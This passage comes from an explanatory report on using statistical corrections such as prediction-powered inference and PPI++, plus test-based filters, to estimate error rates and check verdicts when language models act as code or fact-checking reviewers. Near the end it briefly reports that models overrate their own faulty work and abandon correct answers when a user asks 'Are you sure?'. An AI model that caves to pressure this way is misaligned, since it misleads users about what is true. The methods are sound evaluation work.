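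Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the two error rates at all. People label a random sample of the batch, and the reviewer judges both the sample and the rest. The sample shows how far the reviewer overstates the share of flawed items, and the developer subtracts that amount:

estimate = share flagged in the rest − (share flagged in the sample − share flawed in the sample)

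Suppose GPT-5.4 flags 32.3% of 1,000 modules as flawed. In a random sample of 100 more, it flags 33, but engineers find that only 6 of the 100 are flawed. It overstated the share of flawed modules in the sample by 27 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 is 32.3% − 27%, or 5.3%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the reviewer counts:

estimate = share flawed in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the rest − share flagged in the sample)

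Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 leaves the reviewer out. The software chooses the λ that should give the most precise estimate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to 1,000 reviewed modules and a random sample of 100 labelled ones, with 5% of modules flawed. It shows the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) in percentage points.

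| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| PPI++ | 2.1 | 1.3 |

(The figures are rough, because a sample of 100 would contain only about five flawed modules.)

GPT-5.4's verdicts add almost nothing to the labels, and both simpler methods give a worse estimate than the labels alone. Combining Haiku's verdicts with the labels through PPI++ improves the estimate nearly as much as tripling the number of labels would.

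These methods need a fresh random sample when the share of flawed items changes. Labelling only the items the reviewer flagged would bias the result. Most versions also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer ones that allow this. PPI++ also doesn't make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true figure.

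### Checking a single verdict

A corrected total doesn't show which items are flawed. An engineer who learns that about 50 of 1,000 modules have bugs still has 323 flagged modules to look through. To tell which of them have bugs, the engineer needs evidence from outside the reviewer, such as a simulation. For a factual claim, that evidence is usually the cited source.

Jin and Chen built a filter that checks a model's rejection of a program by testing the model's proposed fix. The filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification.

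| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; reject if this settles nothing |

The test used the fullest of the three prompts, and the results are averages over five models. QuixBugs is a small set of classic algorithms with known bugs.

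| Problems | False rejection before | After | False acceptance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

False rejections fell by more than half on all three sets, but false acceptances rose slightly. The filter accepts a buggy program if the tests don't trigger the bug, and QuixBugs often has shallow tests. The small changes in false acceptance are partly noise, since Gemini's rate fell on two of the sets even though the filter only reconsiders rejections and can't catch a bug the model missed.

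The experiment favours the filter, because the correct programs already pass the benchmark's tests. Running those tests on the original programs alone would have cleared nearly all the correct ones. The remaining false rejections probably come from faulty extra tests or replies without a usable fix.

The proposed fix is more useful when nobody has written tests. A developer can run the original and fixed programs on many inputs and look for one where the outputs differ. A person then only has to decide which output is right, which is usually easier than reviewing the whole program. If the outputs never differ, the fix probably changes nothing that matters.

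### Reading an objection

The two error rates show how much an objection should count before anyone checks it. It multiplies the odds that the item is flawed by

(1 − FA) / FR

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the rate at which a reviewer flags flawed modules divided by the rate at which it flags sound ones. It is 3.3 for GPT-5.4 on hardware and about 55 for Claude Haiku 5.5. If 5% of modules are flawed, a flag from GPT-5.4 raises the probability that a module is flawed to 15%.

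A check can then lower it. Suppose that a simulation would expose 90% of real bugs, and that the flagged module passes. The probability of a bug falls from 15% to

0.15 × 0.10 / (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85) = 1.7%

If a missed bug is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold for rejecting the module is a 10% chance of a bug. The flag alone is then enough to reject the module, and the passed simulation is enough to overrule the flag. If a missed bug were a hundred times as harmful, the threshold would be about 1%, and the module would need another check.

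When a fact-checking reviewer rejects a claim, the reader should check whether it found a contradiction or merely found no support. If it found a contradiction, the reader should open the cited page and check that the passage concerns the same person, place and date. The reader can overrule the objection if the page is out of date, if it doesn't contradict the claim, or if a better source supports the claim, such as the current drug label or the text of a court ruling. If the reviewer merely found no support, the reader should change "refuted" to "insufficient evidence", unless a true claim would almost certainly have left a trace.

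An adversarial reviewer is told to raise objections, so the details of an objection are better evidence of a flaw than the fact that it was raised. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer quote the exact requirement that the code breaks, give an input that makes it fail, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations. An engineer can dismiss the objection if the code handles that input correctly or if the requirement doesn't exist. Even then, the module still has to pass its own check, because reviewers sometimes reject flawed code for a false reason. When missing a flaw would be serious, someone should also try to show that the objection is right before dropping it, as one of Agarwal's agents did with the flaw in lcms2.

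For a scientific paper, there is often no test to run that would settle a reviewer's objection. The author can still check whether the material the reviewer calls missing is in the paper, and whether the reviewer's standard fits the claim and the field. If an experiment is impossible, that is a reason to overrule a demand for it, though the paper's conclusion may still need softer wording.

When a model objects to its own work without pressure, the objection is worth checking, because models tend to rate their own faulty work too highly. A change of mind after "Are you sure?" is much weaker evidence of an error, since models also abandon right answers when challenged. The user can apply the same outside check, such as a test or a source, to both the original and the revision, and keep the original unless the revision does better. If no such check exists, a model from another family can compare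 the two in a fresh session, without being told which came first.
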